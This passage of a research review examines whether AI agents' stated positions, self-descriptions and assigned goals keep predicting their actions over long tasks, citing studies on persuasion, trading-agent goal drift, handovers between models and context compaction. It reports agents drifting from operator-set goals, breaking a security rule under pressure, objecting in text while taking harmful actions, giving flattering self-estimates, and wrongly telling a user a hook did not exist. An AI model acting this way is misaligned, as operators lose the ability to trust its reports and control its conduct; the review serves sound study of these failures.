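| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 1.7 | 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 10.6 | 14.9 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 23.3 | 10.8 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 25.6 | 9.5 | 23.6 |
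| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |

Reading and research used the same 51 political questions, so their results are directly comparable. Every model changed more of its stated positions after reading than after research. The research agent mostly collected short excerpts and wrote summaries, so less of each work reached the model's context.

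Part of the difference between GPT-5's figures of 54.7% after debate and 1.7% after research may come from the questions rather than from debating or researching. The debates were about moral dilemmas and borderline safety requests, on which models from different companies often disagreed.

The models also compare differently on stated positions than on actions. GPT-5 changed its stated position in debates about twice as often as Claude 4 Sonnet, but both changed about 40% of their decisions. After research, GPT-5 hardly changed its stated positions but made a different tool choice 9.9% of the time.

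### Positions settle before decisions do

Geng and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet with 2 to 10 rounds of persuasion. The models' stated positions shifted in the first rounds and then leveled off, while their decisions kept changing over further rounds.

If a developer asks an agent for its position at rounds 4 and 10 and gets the same answer, the agent's decisions may still have changed in between. To check the agent's conduct, the developer has to give it a decision to make.

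In the debate and persuasion tests, however, the model only wrote what it would decide after reading a scenario, such as one in which a city official deals with a street performance that lacks some permits. The models made real tool calls only after reading or research, and the study doesn't report how those calls changed as the context grew. The different time courses are therefore better evidence of a difference between abstract and concrete questions than of a difference between words and actions.

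A model's words and tool use can also diverge without a long context. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) gave four models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as agent tasks, and the models' apparent values differed strikingly between the two formats. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety test of models that call tools, covers 16,822 cases in which a model made a substantive tool call. In 8.57% of them, the model refused or objected in its text but took the harmful action anyway. For Llama 4 Scout, the figure was 50%.

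### More reading, and which sentences matter

The researchers compared four of the models' positions after 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens of reading. With two conservative texts, longer reading generally produced larger shifts. With two progressive texts, positions usually shifted early or not at all. The models leaned progressive at the start, so they had more room to move in the conservative direction. A rule such as "ask again every 20,000 tokens" would suit one kind of text better than the other.

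The researchers then used ten of the political questions to look for the sentences responsible for the shifts. Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading the full conservative texts, and still changed 90% when the researchers masked the 200 sentences most relevant to each question. They conclude that the shifts come mainly from the broader framing of a text. But Grok 4 also changed 90% of its answers when it read only those 200 sentences, so either part of the text was enough, as expected if a book repeats its case many times. Repeated warnings make leave-one-out attribution difficult for the same reason.

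### How much of a shift could be noise

Like the scores in Zhang and Sun's study of removed steps, a shift rate includes changes due to random sampling. If an agent picks one of two options with probability p whatever its context, two independent choices differ with probability

2p(1 − p).

An agent that makes its usual choice 95% of the time will appear to shift in 9.5% of cases, and one that makes it 85% of the time will appear to shift in 25.5%. These shift rates are very close to the tool-choice figures for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

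The results for individual texts strengthen this suspicion. GPT-5 changed between 5% and 16% of its tool choices whichever text it had read, and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed between 23% and 33%. If the reading had caused most of these changes, the rates would probably differ more between texts. GPT-5's 9.9% after research is about 4 of 39 tool tasks. The contrast with 1.7% for stated positions may only mean that GPT-5 chooses tools less consistently than it states positions.

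Grok 4's results are much harder to attribute to noise. It changed 59% to 70% of its tool choices after four of the conservative texts, but only 10% to 23% after the progressive ones. Those four texts also moved its agreement ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, an average of 45 to 56 points away from its initial stance. GPT-5's 72.7% shift under fact-based persuasion also exceeds the formula's maximum of 50%.

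(The figures for individual texts don't always average to those in the main table. Grok 4's tool choices after reading come to 32.5% instead of 23.3%, so small differences between models shouldn't carry much weight.)

In AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), Geng argues that the shifts in stated positions are systematic, citing statistical tests and the shifts' consistent direction. The consistent direction is good evidence that the shifts after reading are systematic. But the reported tests of individual models check whether the shift rate is above zero, which would be true of any agent with some randomness. They lack a control in which the agent is asked for its position twice with no reading or arguing in between.

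How often answers would differ in such a control depends on the model. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) repeated a set of judgments about persuasion three times. GPT-5.5 gave the same answer all three times in 89.8% of cases, but MiniMax-M2.5 did so in only 58.5%. The noise floor therefore has to be measured on the same model with the same kind of question.

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, studied what happens when a company replaces the model behind an agent. They ran each agent twice in fresh sessions and counted a difference between models as drift only if it exceeded the difference between those two runs. All three models stated a full commitment to following policy but made different decisions under pressure, so an operator who asked only about that commitment would have missed the change.

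### Repetitions on newer models

The models in Geng's study date from 2025. The closest replication on newer models is *Jagged Judges* (2026). Researchers at Meta had nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, judge borderline texts, for example as safe or unsafe, and then challenged each verdict for ten turns. They also measured a noise floor, the share of verdicts that changed when they repeated the question, added random characters to the prompt or swapped the order of two arguments. It ranged from 2% to 9%, depending on the model.

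The challenges changed many more verdicts. The table shows the average percentage of verdicts that differed from the original after one turn and after ten. On the 1–5 scale, only changes of at least two points count.

| Challenge | Two options: turn 1 | Two options: turn 10 | 1–5 scale: turn 1 | 1–5 scale: turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0 | 26.7 | 0.5 | 12.3 |
| Invented claim that other reviewers disagree | 32.3 | 43.5 | 22.0 | 39.6 |
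| Arguments adapted by another model | 30.5 | 54.5 | 10.2 | 44.5 |

Models tended to change their verdict on the first turn or not at all when given two options, but drifted over several turns when using a 1–5 scale. The response format can therefore affect whether an explanation seems to stop being valid suddenly or gradually. Geng and colleagues may have found early changes in stated positions partly because they used a two-way choice.

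Consistency under repetition also poorly predicted consistency under pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest noise floor of the nine models, at 2%, but changed 44% of its verdicts under sustained pressure. These rates would be lower for ordinary texts, because the tests used selected hard cases. In a check on one dataset without that selection, the share of verdicts that changed under the scripted challenges was 5 to 13 percentage points lower.

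GPT-6 Luna, a still newer model, held its position much better, though on an easier question. In *To Manipulate or Not*, Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil (2026) had Luna and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite discuss the cause of climate change for 20 rounds and rate their positions from 0 to 6. When Luna had no assigned side, its average rating moved by about 0.1 or less. Gemini's moved by 0.63 or 0.93, depending on its opponent. But Luna started at 5.91 in favor of human causes, for which the scientific evidence is strong, so its stability doesn't show how it would respond to a contested moral question.

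Siahkamari and colleagues also estimated each model's position throughout the debate, on the same scale, from whether it accepted or rejected the other's arguments. When the model was asked directly for its rating, its answer matched this estimate in only about a third of turns. An observer who reads the conversation may therefore report a different position from one who asks the model.

Comparing an agent's later positions with its first reply can also miss a change. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) follows ten models through five-turn conversations. When users asked directly for an opinion, the models drifted toward the user's side in 51.0% of conversations. When users raised the topic indirectly, the rate was lower, at 36.3%, largely because the models had already conceded the user's arguments in the first reply. A baseline should therefore be recorded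 before the conversation starts.

### When a change of position is reasonable

An agent should sometimes change its position, as the booking agent should when it learns that the billing warning is obsolete, but such changes are hard to distinguish from faults.

*AGM-Bench* tests models against standards from the logic of belief revision. A reasoner should accept new information, avoid contradictions, change no more than it has to, and leave unrelated beliefs alone. The seven frontier models tested usually met the first two requirements and systematically violated the last two. This suggests also asking an agent about a few positions unrelated to what it has learned. If it has learned that the billing warning is obsolete, its view of the parser should change, but its view on deleting customer records shouldn't.

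By this standard, some of the political shifts look excessive. The arguments in a conservative book might justify some movement, but many of these works are famous and the models' training data probably included their arguments, so the text offered little new evidence. A reader who knows that a book argues for one side should also discount it. Shifts on moral dilemmas are harder to assess, because a good counterargument can be reason enough to change one's mind and there is no agreed answer to check against.

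Most of the judging tasks have correct answers. In *Jagged Judges*, 56% to 63% of changes under scripted challenges moved away from the correct verdict, as did 70% of those under adaptive persuasion, so the models were not using the challenges to correct their mistakes. Pressure need not work especially well on correct verdicts to produce these figures. If a judge starts out right 60% of the time and changes verdicts at random, 60% of the changes will be for the worse.

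### Was the self-description ever valid?

An agent's description of its own behavior may have been uninformative even from the start. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this in *Strangers to Themselves* on 12 model configurations from six developers, using nine evaluations.

One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, in each of many exam subjects. The researchers also asked the model to predict these rates, and calculated the correlation r between its predictions and the measurements. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the measured rates, and 0 would mean that they were useless for identifying the subjects where the model gave in more often. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would give in 0% of the time in every subject, so its predictions could not show where it gives in most.

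The table shows average correlations over all nine evaluations, using different sources of predictions.

| Source of the prediction | r |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, given its measured behavior in other situations | 0.19 |
| The model about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about "capable AI agents in general", given the questions | 0.28 |
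| Other models' answers about themselves, given the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior better than its own answers did. Part of this lead may come from averaging, which cancels some of the individual models' errors. But in a comparison that didn't average the answers first, each model's answers correlated almost as well with other models' behavior (0.25) as with its own (0.27), so they contained almost nothing specific to the model that gave them.

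In tests where agents had to follow a company's policy, as much as 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model, so each model had something particular to know about itself. More capable models were not detectably better at knowing it. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro seemed to understand AI assistants in general better, but not themselves. Asking models about themselves did clearly make their answers more flattering. When given only a description, they estimated their own rates of harmful behavior as 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general.

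An agent's self-description may seem to stay valid during a long task even if it was never informative. If the agent is describing how AI assistants behave in general, it can repeat that description at step 200 regardless of how its own behavior has changed.

The result applies to general tendencies, such as how often a model gives in to users. Explanations of single answers were informative in the study by Mayne and colleagues. The models in the agent evaluations also saw only the opening situation, and it is hard to forecast a long interaction from that. A reason tied to one decision ("I left the parser alone because billing relies on it") is therefore more likely to be informative than a promise about future conduct, although it covers less.

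### Training explanations to follow behavior

Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of each model's own measured behavior to see whether this would make their self-descriptions more accurate. The models got better at the kind of prediction they had practiced, but the improvement didn't carry over broadly to other evaluations. The training also changed how the models behaved, so their self-descriptions partly described their behavior before training.

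Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found conditions under which a model's explanations stay accurate as its behavior changes. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as "Hint: A", and recorded its answers with and without the hint. They then trained it to predict how its answer would change if the hint were removed. The target answers for this task came from the original model and stayed fixed throughout training. A second part of the training penalized the model for departing from its original behavior.

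The model's behavior drifted somewhat despite the penalty for drift. When the new behavior called for a different explanation than the original model's behavior did, the model's explanation matched the new behavior 79% of the time, even though its training examples described the old behavior. The figure was 82% for moral judgments of stories from Reddit and 63% for decisions to refuse a request. Without the penalty, the model's explanations matched the original model's behavior better than its own.

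The penalty seems to work by keeping the training examples roughly true of the model as it changes. When Guo and colleagues controlled the share of examples that agreed with the model's current behavior, the effect appeared at 70% or above and collapsed at 60% or below. They also taught the model how to answer invented nonsense questions without giving it any explanations for them, and it then explained its behavior on those questions correctly 90.5% of the time.

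They also found signs that the model's answers and explanations share a mechanism. When they copied activations from one question to another, the copies that changed the model's answer also tended to change its explanation, with a correlation of 0.89. This may be why their training succeeded where training on general tendencies did not. The model can compute the effect of one hint on one answer while it reads the question. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a rate across hundreds of situations isn't represented in any single pass through the model, so training can only teach the model to recite it.

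In Guo's experiments, however, behavior changed because training altered the weights. During a long task, the weights stay fixed while the context changes, and nobody has tested whether the explanations stay accurate under that kind of change. The booking agent would be a good test case. At steps 10, 100 and 200, researchers could ask a copy of it whether it would edit parser.py if the billing warning were gone, then remove every copy of the warning in a forked replay and see what it does. If the answers stayed accurate, researchers could ask the agent instead of running many of the compute-heavy removals that attribution needs. The test would have to cover one cue at a time, since Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on a single kind of cue.

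## Explaining a trading agent by its assigned goal

Operators usually choose an agent's goal themselves and write it into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context. The obvious goal ascription is then "It does this because we told it to pursue X", which predicts the agent's behavior at every later step. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested how long such predictions hold for a simulated stock trader.

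### The trading task

The agent manages investments at a fictional hedge fund. Its system prompt gives it a goal, either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each step is one quarter, and the agent starts it with news, new money and a list of stocks with growth forecasts. It has tools for looking up emissions and for buying and selling stocks. Fast-growing stocks are always heavy emitters and clean ones always grow slowly, so each trade serves only one of the goals.

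In the 30-step pressure test, the agent received news articles and emails with arguments for the other goal. For example, a pension fund might complain that the fund's environmental rules were costing retirees money. If the agent started to stray from its assigned goal, it also received articles praising the new strategy. None of the messages contained a direct instruction to change its goal.

In the goal-switching test, an agent whose real goal was low emissions first had to maximize profits until the fund managed $5 billion, and then switch to its real goal. The researchers decided in advance when the fund would reach that amount, after 2 to 64 steps, and the agent had to check a tool to notice. They then scored ten more steps, with or without pressure to keep pursuing profits. The profit phase alone took up about 3,000 tokens of context in the shortest version and 91,000 in the longest.

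### Drift by action and by omission

An agent can depart from its goal by buying the wrong stocks or by failing to sell them, so Arike and colleagues used two scores. The first, φ, is the share of the available money that the agent invested in stocks that fit its goal. The second, ψ, is the share of its final portfolio in stocks that fit the subgoal instead. A baseline run shows how the same model behaves with no pressure and no subgoal.

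drift by action = max(0, φ_baseline − φ_test)

drift by omission = max(0, ψ_test − ψ_baseline)

If an agent puts 80% of its money into suitable stocks in the baseline run and 60% in the test, its action score is 0.2. Unspent money also counts against the agent.

The two scores can differ greatly. Suppose an agent starts the final ten steps with $600 million in stocks, 95% of it in heavy emitters. It receives $20 million per quarter, spends all of it on clean stocks and sells nothing. Its action score is 0. But if prices stay the same, heavy emitters still make up $570 million of its $800 million portfolio, so its omission score is 0.71 (assuming a baseline of zero).

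### How long the assigned goal predicted the trades

The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs per condition. When the prompt only stated the goal, all four drifted under pressure. Their action scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A stronger prompt, with the sentence "your one and only goal is to maximize profits" and an instruction to ignore emissions completely, removed most of the drift.

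The goal-switching test always used the stronger wording, but the agents drifted again, and they drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps, even without pressure. Claude 3.5 Haiku kept buying the right stocks, but the longer the profit phase had lasted, the more of its old holdings it failed to sell.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an action score of 0 in all 240 of its goal-switching runs. But *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, the later conference version by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, gives it an omission score of 0.72 in the hardest condition, where it pursued profits for 64 steps before the pressure began. The explanation "it is minimizing emissions" was therefore still valid for Sonnet's purchases but no longer valid for its sales. The abstract's phrase "nearly perfect goal adherence" fits only the purchases.

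At the end of each run, the researchers also asked the agent to state its goal. The answers broadly matched the drift scores, but Sonnet named the right goal every time, even in the condition where it had kept most of its heavy emitters. In one GPT-4o run, stating the goal led the agent to list the stocks it should have sold. Asking an agent for its goal can therefore remind it of that goal and change the behavior the question was meant to check.

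Drift doesn't necessarily keep growing with the context. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift leveled off in conversations with many turns, and that reminders of the goal lowered the level where it settled. An explanation based on the agent's assigned goal could therefore lose some of its predictive value early in a task and keep the rest.

### Taking over from a drifting agent

Arike and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet continue from profit phases that GPT-4o mini had generated. Sonnet's action scores then rose above zero for the first time, although most of the differences in this experiment were not statistically significant.

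In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) mainly tested such takeovers. They first repeated the 30-step pressure test, with profit as the goal, on seven newer model configurations and found practically no drift in any of them. GPT-4o mini still drifted, so the researchers gave one of its drifting runs to each newer model as if it were the model's own history, then let the model trade for ten more steps under the same prompt and pressure.

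For these tests they used a score based on the current portfolio:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in suitable stocks − money in unsuitable stocks) / total money

If the agent has invested everything, this is simply the share in unsuitable stocks. An agent can return to 0 by selling them.

The researchers also had models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had completed a subgoal phase of 16 or 32 steps and then traded for ten more steps. In a separate reversal test, each model pursued profits for 15 steps before the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to low emissions, leaving its own history in place. The table shows which models consistently returned to the assigned goal after a takeover and which reliably adopted the new goal after the reversal.

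| Model | Takeover after pressure | Takeover, 16-step subgoal | Takeover, 32-step subgoal | Goal reversed in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | No | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | No | No | No |
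| Qwen3-235B | No | No | No | No |

The failures varied in severity. After taking over the run under pressure, Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash generally made trades that increased the drift. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude, which reason at length before acting, usually identified the right goal but failed to bring the portfolio back in line with it. After the subgoal phases, most models invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks.

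A model that takes over inherits the portfolio as well as the history, so part of its drift score may only reflect slow selling. The new purchases by Qwen3 and Gemini are better evidence that they inherited the drift itself. All the takeovers after pressure used the same GPT-4o mini run, and different models might have drifted after a different run.

The results also depended on the task. Menon and colleagues built a second simulation in which the agent orders an emergency-room queue. It must put insured patients first, but it receives messages urging it to put the sickest first. Of the models that took over from GPT-4o mini under pressure, only Qwen3 showed notable remaining drift. The researchers suspect that sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio.

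For an operator, the worrying case is a mid-task handover, for example from a cheap model to a stronger one. The stronger model's good behavior in its own runs would be poor evidence of how it behaves when it takes over another model's run.

### What early behavior cannot settle

Suppose a trading agent has bought the most profitable stocks for 30 quarters, as instructed. It may be pursuing profit, or it may have read the goal at the start and simply continued the pattern in its record since then. Both explanations predict another profitable purchase in quarter 31.

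More quarters of the same kind don't help. Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two explanations after seeing the trades:

P(goal | trades) / P(record | trades) = [P(goal) / P(record)] × [P(trades | goal) / P(trades | record)]

If both explanations give each trade a probability of 0.95, the last fraction equals 1 no matter how many trades there are, so the observer's odds after 30 quarters are the same as at the start.

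The odds change only when pursuing the goal and continuing the record would lead to different purchases. Suppose the agent now has a history full of clean but unprofitable purchases. If it pursues profit, the probability that its next purchase is profitable should still be 0.95. If it continues the record, that probability might be 0.10. A single profitable purchase then multiplies the odds in favor of the goal by 9.5, more than the 30 earlier quarters did together.

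Arike and colleagues point out that an agent can pass the ordinary pressure test by repeating its first responses, so a perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. The goal-switching, takeover and reversal tests are more informative because an agent that continues the record of earlier trades makes the wrong ones.

Even these tests don't fully identify a goal. Arghal and colleagues note that observers who can design an agent's environments could in principle infer its goal from its behavior, but only under strong assumptions, such as that the agent pursues the goal optimally. They think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for language-model agents. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that observers are often unsure of a model's beliefs as well as its goals, so many combinations of the two fit the same actions. For example, a trading agent that keeps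 its investments in heavy emitters may want the profits, or may believe it needs permission to sell.

Neither explanation covers both results for the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash, which followed the record after the takeover but the prompt after the reversal. A mild preference for low emissions would explain both, because the inherited drift and the new goal both favored low-emission stocks. In another test, Gemini usually followed a user message that contradicted the system prompt and asked for low emissions. But it also ignored 30 steps of environmental pressure when it started with a clean history, so any such preference must be weak. Running the takeover test with the two goals exchanged would help settle whether the preference exists.

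### Why agents leave the assigned goal

Arike and colleagues varied the profit phase to find out what caused the drift. When they replaced it with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, most drift scores were much lower, so distance from the prompt wasn't the main cause. When they emptied the context but left the portfolio as it was, drift no longer grew with the length of the profit phase. This is good evidence that the record of earlier trading contributes to the drift and that the portfolio's growing complexity doesn't.

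They also replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings. The more of these strings the context contained, the more the agents drifted, apparently because they copied even meaningless replies. The researchers call this result only suggestive, since most correlations with the original drift scores were not significant.

Other studies support the idea. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found that agents treat their own past responses as examples to copy, and that in the same situation, a longer context strengthens this tendency. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) similarly reports that errors in the context lead to more errors. Gemma 3 12B worked correctly for longer when the researchers showed it only its most recent turns.

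An agent told to make money first might come to treat that subgoal as its main goal. If so, it should name profit as its goal and keep buying profitable stocks. GPT-4o mini sometimes named profit, but the other three models in the 2025 study never did when they weren't under pressure. When those three misstated the goal, they almost always described a mixture of profit and the assigned goal. The newer models usually named the right goal and invested new money accordingly, which doesn't look like a change of purpose. But emptying the context can't separate this explanation from imitation, because it removes the record both depend on.

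The original prompt told agents to use all of their "quarterly budget" for the goal but didn't make clear whether they should also sell older investments. Menon and colleagues added a sentence stating that the whole budget included previous investments. In the takeover test after pressure, GPT-5-mini's adherence then went from imperfect to consistently perfect. Most other models drifted about as much as before or slightly less, and the standard Gemini drifted slightly more.

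Ambiguity therefore explains much of GPT-5-mini's apparent drift in that test but little of the apparent drift in the other models. Even with the explicit wording, Qwen3 identified two stocks as prime candidates for sale in one run but kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders". It may have been too cautious about its authority, and it doesn't seem to have lost the goal.

**Values from training.** Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a rule in the system prompt and a series of 12 tasks, with comments in the code arguing against the rule. When the rule favored speed over a security check, GPT-5 mini broke it in no runs at first and in all ten by the ninth task. When the rule favored security, it showed little drift. This model had held to its goal under pressure in the trading task, so an operator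 can't assume that resistance in one setting carries over to another. (Some violations without any pressure may have been mistakes, since a model that judged the transcripts found no sign that the agents had planned them.)

Some apparent drift may not come from the agent's history. *FinPersona-Bench* (Safder, Gull and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models as traders over 200 simulated days, with or without a reminder of their instructions at every step. In a market crash, the gap in losses between the two versions grew 4.4-fold from the first quarter of the simulation to the last. The paper attributes this to accumulating context, but it also describes the agent as stateless, seeing only its fixed instructions and the current market data. If so, no context accumulates, and the gap may have grown because losses add up and the market changes.

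### When changing course is the right reading

A critic could reply that some of these agents understood their situation correctly. Real portfolio managers are supposed to listen to clients, and a fund's strategy can change. If it has, an agent that changes with it is still doing what its employer wants. "It follows the fund's instructions" would still describe that agent after "it pursues profit" had stopped being accurate.

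Arike and colleagues took several precautions against this objection. The messages contained no instructions to adopt another goal, and the reasons in them were unrelated to the assigned goal, so that an agent told to cut emissions couldn't conclude that chasing profits was a better way to cut them. About every fifth step, the agent received a message from management that no investments were available, partly to show that management was present and would say so if it wanted a new strategy.

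These precautions work better for some conditions than for others. The management message also invited the agent to "reflect on the company's strategy", which could suggest that the strategy was open to change. With the plain prompt, giving weight to a pension fund's complaint is a defensible reading of a manager's job. The stronger wording removed most of that drift, and it made a larger relative difference for the two more capable models, as expected if they had been interpreting a loose instruction. Giving weight to the complaint is much harder to defend when the prompt includes "one and only goal".

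In the takeover test, the inherited history contains purchases of clean stocks and praise for them, so a model could infer that the fund had adopted a new policy. After taking over, Qwen3 wrote of the fund's "commitment to sustainability" as an established fact. But its system prompt still included the instruction to ignore emissions, and GPT-5.1 drew the right conclusion from the same history.

The reversal test avoids the problem because the instructions change, so an agent that sticks to its old behavior is wrong. In one run, the thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed its mistake and wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" The standard version kept buying oil companies. An observer who scored only consistency with past behavior would have rated the standard version higher.

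The reply is stronger for the coding study, because some of the comments were notices from auditors or the legal department forbidding exactly what the system prompt required. A careful human engineer might also have stopped to comply or ask. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that there is no standard criterion for telling acceptable adaptation from goal drift. Until there is one, operators can at least state in the prompt who may change the goal and how, so that later departures are easier to judge.

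## A coding agent's decision before and after its context is summarized

The trading agents' goal was always in their system prompt, but compaction can remove the text that records a decision an agent reaches during a task. Woolford and Suzuki found a coding session where this happened and restarted it more than 250 times from the moment before compaction to see how often the agent would still carry out its decision.

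### A plan that became "impossible"

The session came from a tool that generates coding projects in bulk. The agent used the open model Qwen3.8-27B and worked in Pi, a program that runs coding agents in a terminal. Claude Sonnet played the user, who complained that text copied from Pi with the mouse came out with stray line breaks, spaces and indentation. The user wanted an explanation, a normal Pi extension (an add-on) that fixed one case, and a list of anything extensions couldn't fix.

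The agent investigated for 333 log entries. It worked out that Pi passes extensions the live object that runs its terminal interface (TUI), and that an extension could "hook" this object's copy function, or replace it with one that cleans the text first. In its reasoning, the agent wrote "decision: capture the TUI via an invisible widget and wrap the instance method." By entry 152, it had also seen Pi's copy function working in its test setup.

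Compaction happened at entry 334, before the agent had written any of the extension, and the new context contained none of the reasoning about the decision. At entry 381 the agent wrote that there were "no hooks for clipboard/selection". It then built a workaround and told the user, "The mouse-selection copy has no hook". When the user pushed back, the agent found the hook again, so the information it needed had been available throughout.

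### Restarting from one saved point

Woolford and Suzuki saved the session at entry 333, including the project files, the agent's home directory and the terminal log. Every run in the main experiment started from this copy. The context was already over Pi's limit, so each run began with a compaction. The researchers varied only the compaction method, running each of three methods 35 times. They stopped each run when the agent returned control to the user, or after 90 minutes.

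Pi's default method has the model write a summary under fixed headings. The other two, pi-vcc and Woolford's transparent-compact-pi (TC), shorten the history by fixed rules without calling a model. The table shows what each method leaves in the context.

| | Pi's default | pi-vcc | TC |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Summarized | First request, cut short | All, word for word |
| Agent's visible text | Summarized | Most recent stretch | All, word for word |
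| Tool calls | Summarized | One line each, recent stretch only | A short signature for every call |
| Note on what is missing | No | No | Yes |
| Tool for looking up older history | None | Yes, without the reasoning | Yes, including the reasoning |

All three methods drop the agent's reasoning, and Pi doesn't show it to the model that writes the summary. So the written decision was missing from every compacted context, and only TC's lookup tool could retrieve it.

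A run counted as "kept" if the agent had committed code (saved it to the project's version history) that hooked into Pi's own mouse copy, so that text selected in the ordinary way was copied clean. After the researchers shuffled the runs and removed words that could reveal the method, three instances of Claude Opus scored them from the code and the agent's final message. They agreed on every run in the main experiment. GPT-6.1 Sol later scored 305 packets from this and the follow-up experiments and matched every original score. GPT-6 Luna matched only 237, mostly because its file search skipped the hidden folders that held many of the extensions.

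An agent might also change its decision without compaction. To measure this, the researchers ran 15 more restarts with compaction switched off and a larger context window.

### How often the decision survived

| Method | Kept | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compaction | 15 of 15 | 100% | 80–100% |
| TC | 24 of 35 | 69% | 52–81% |
| Pi's default | 13 of 35 | 37% | 23–54% |
| pi-vcc | 12 of 35 | 34% | 21–51% |

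The Wilson intervals show which true rates fit the counts reasonably well. When all n runs succeed, the lower limit is n/(n + 3.84), or 15/18.84 ≈ 0.80 for 15 runs. Success in all 15 runs is therefore still consistent with an agent that changes course about one time in five.

TC is probably better than Pi's default in this session, even though their intervals overlap slightly, because the interval for the difference between them runs from 8 to 50 percentage points. The advantage could be modest or very large. The results for pi-vcc and Pi's default differ by a single run, and a true difference of 20 points in either direction would also fit those counts.

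The runs without compaction had to use the same model with more heavily compressed weights, to make room for the longer context. This doesn't seem to explain their perfect score, because TC kept the decision in 7 of 10 runs with those weights, about its usual rate.

All these intervals describe how much the results would vary if the researchers restarted this session again. A thousand more restarts would make the intervals much narrower, but they would still apply to only one decision in one session.

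### Doubts without their answers

Six of the 15 agents without compaction also had doubts. They wondered whether they could easily hook the copy function, whether the hook would break too easily, or whether it would count as a normal extension. All six decided in favor of the hook, most within an entry or two, because their context still contained the reasoning that had settled these questions.

After compaction, the agents raised the same doubts but often settled them the other way. In 35 of the 56 runs in the main experiment that didn't keep the decision, the agent ended up believing that an extension couldn't hook Pi's copy function. The code hadn't changed, and the agents had found no new evidence against the plan. Agents reading the same lines of Pi's code reached opposite conclusions, with one calling the copy function "fixed at construction" and another planning to overwrite it.

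Pi's default summaries contained the false belief from the start. Of the 35 summaries, 26 stated as fact that the agent couldn't hook or reach the copy function, and 5 left the question open. The model that wrote them was given a record of the investigation without its outcome, and it presented the open question as a negative finding. Some agents then treated this finding as their own. One wrote "I confirmed earlier there's no public API to intercept copySelection", although the claim had come from the summary. Woolford and Suzuki compare this to choice blindness, in which people who are secretly handed the option they rejected justify having chosen it.

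But the false statement alone doesn't explain the outcomes. In the Qwen runs, the summary's statement about the hook had no clear link to whether the agent kept the decision, and several agents overturned a strongly negative summary within a few dozen entries.

Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, also found that a false sentence in a summary doesn't always change what an agent does. Chu searched summaries that two small open models wrote for themselves during simulated office and coding tasks, looking for restrictions that nothing in the record supported. AI readers confirmed such restrictions in 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of the other's. These are probably underestimates, because the readers checked only the summaries that an automatic filter had flagged. Chu then restarted the agents from the point where their context was summarized, with the false sentences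 replaced by neutral filler. In the main planned test, the agents asked for confirmation in 119 of 148 runs with the filler and 126 of 148 with the original summaries, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### What carried the decision across

TC differs from the other methods in several ways, so Woolford and Suzuki tested two reduced versions of it. In the first, they removed the guidance text, which describes what is missing, instructs the agent to treat its earlier statements as claims to check, and explains how to look things up. Without it, the agent kept the decision in 20 of 35 runs, compared with 24 of 35 for the full version. The interval for the effect of removing the text runs from a drop of 32 percentage points to a gain of 11, so the guidance could help a lot or not at all.

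The guidance did change what the agents looked up. With it, 8 of their 37 lookups were about the design or earlier decisions, and six of these returned the original plan. Five of the six agents that received the plan adopted it at once and kept the decision. The sixth looked it up only after re-reading Pi's code and settling on another approach. Without the guidance, the agents also made 37 lookups, but none were about the design. They could have retrieved the decision but apparently had no reason to look for it.

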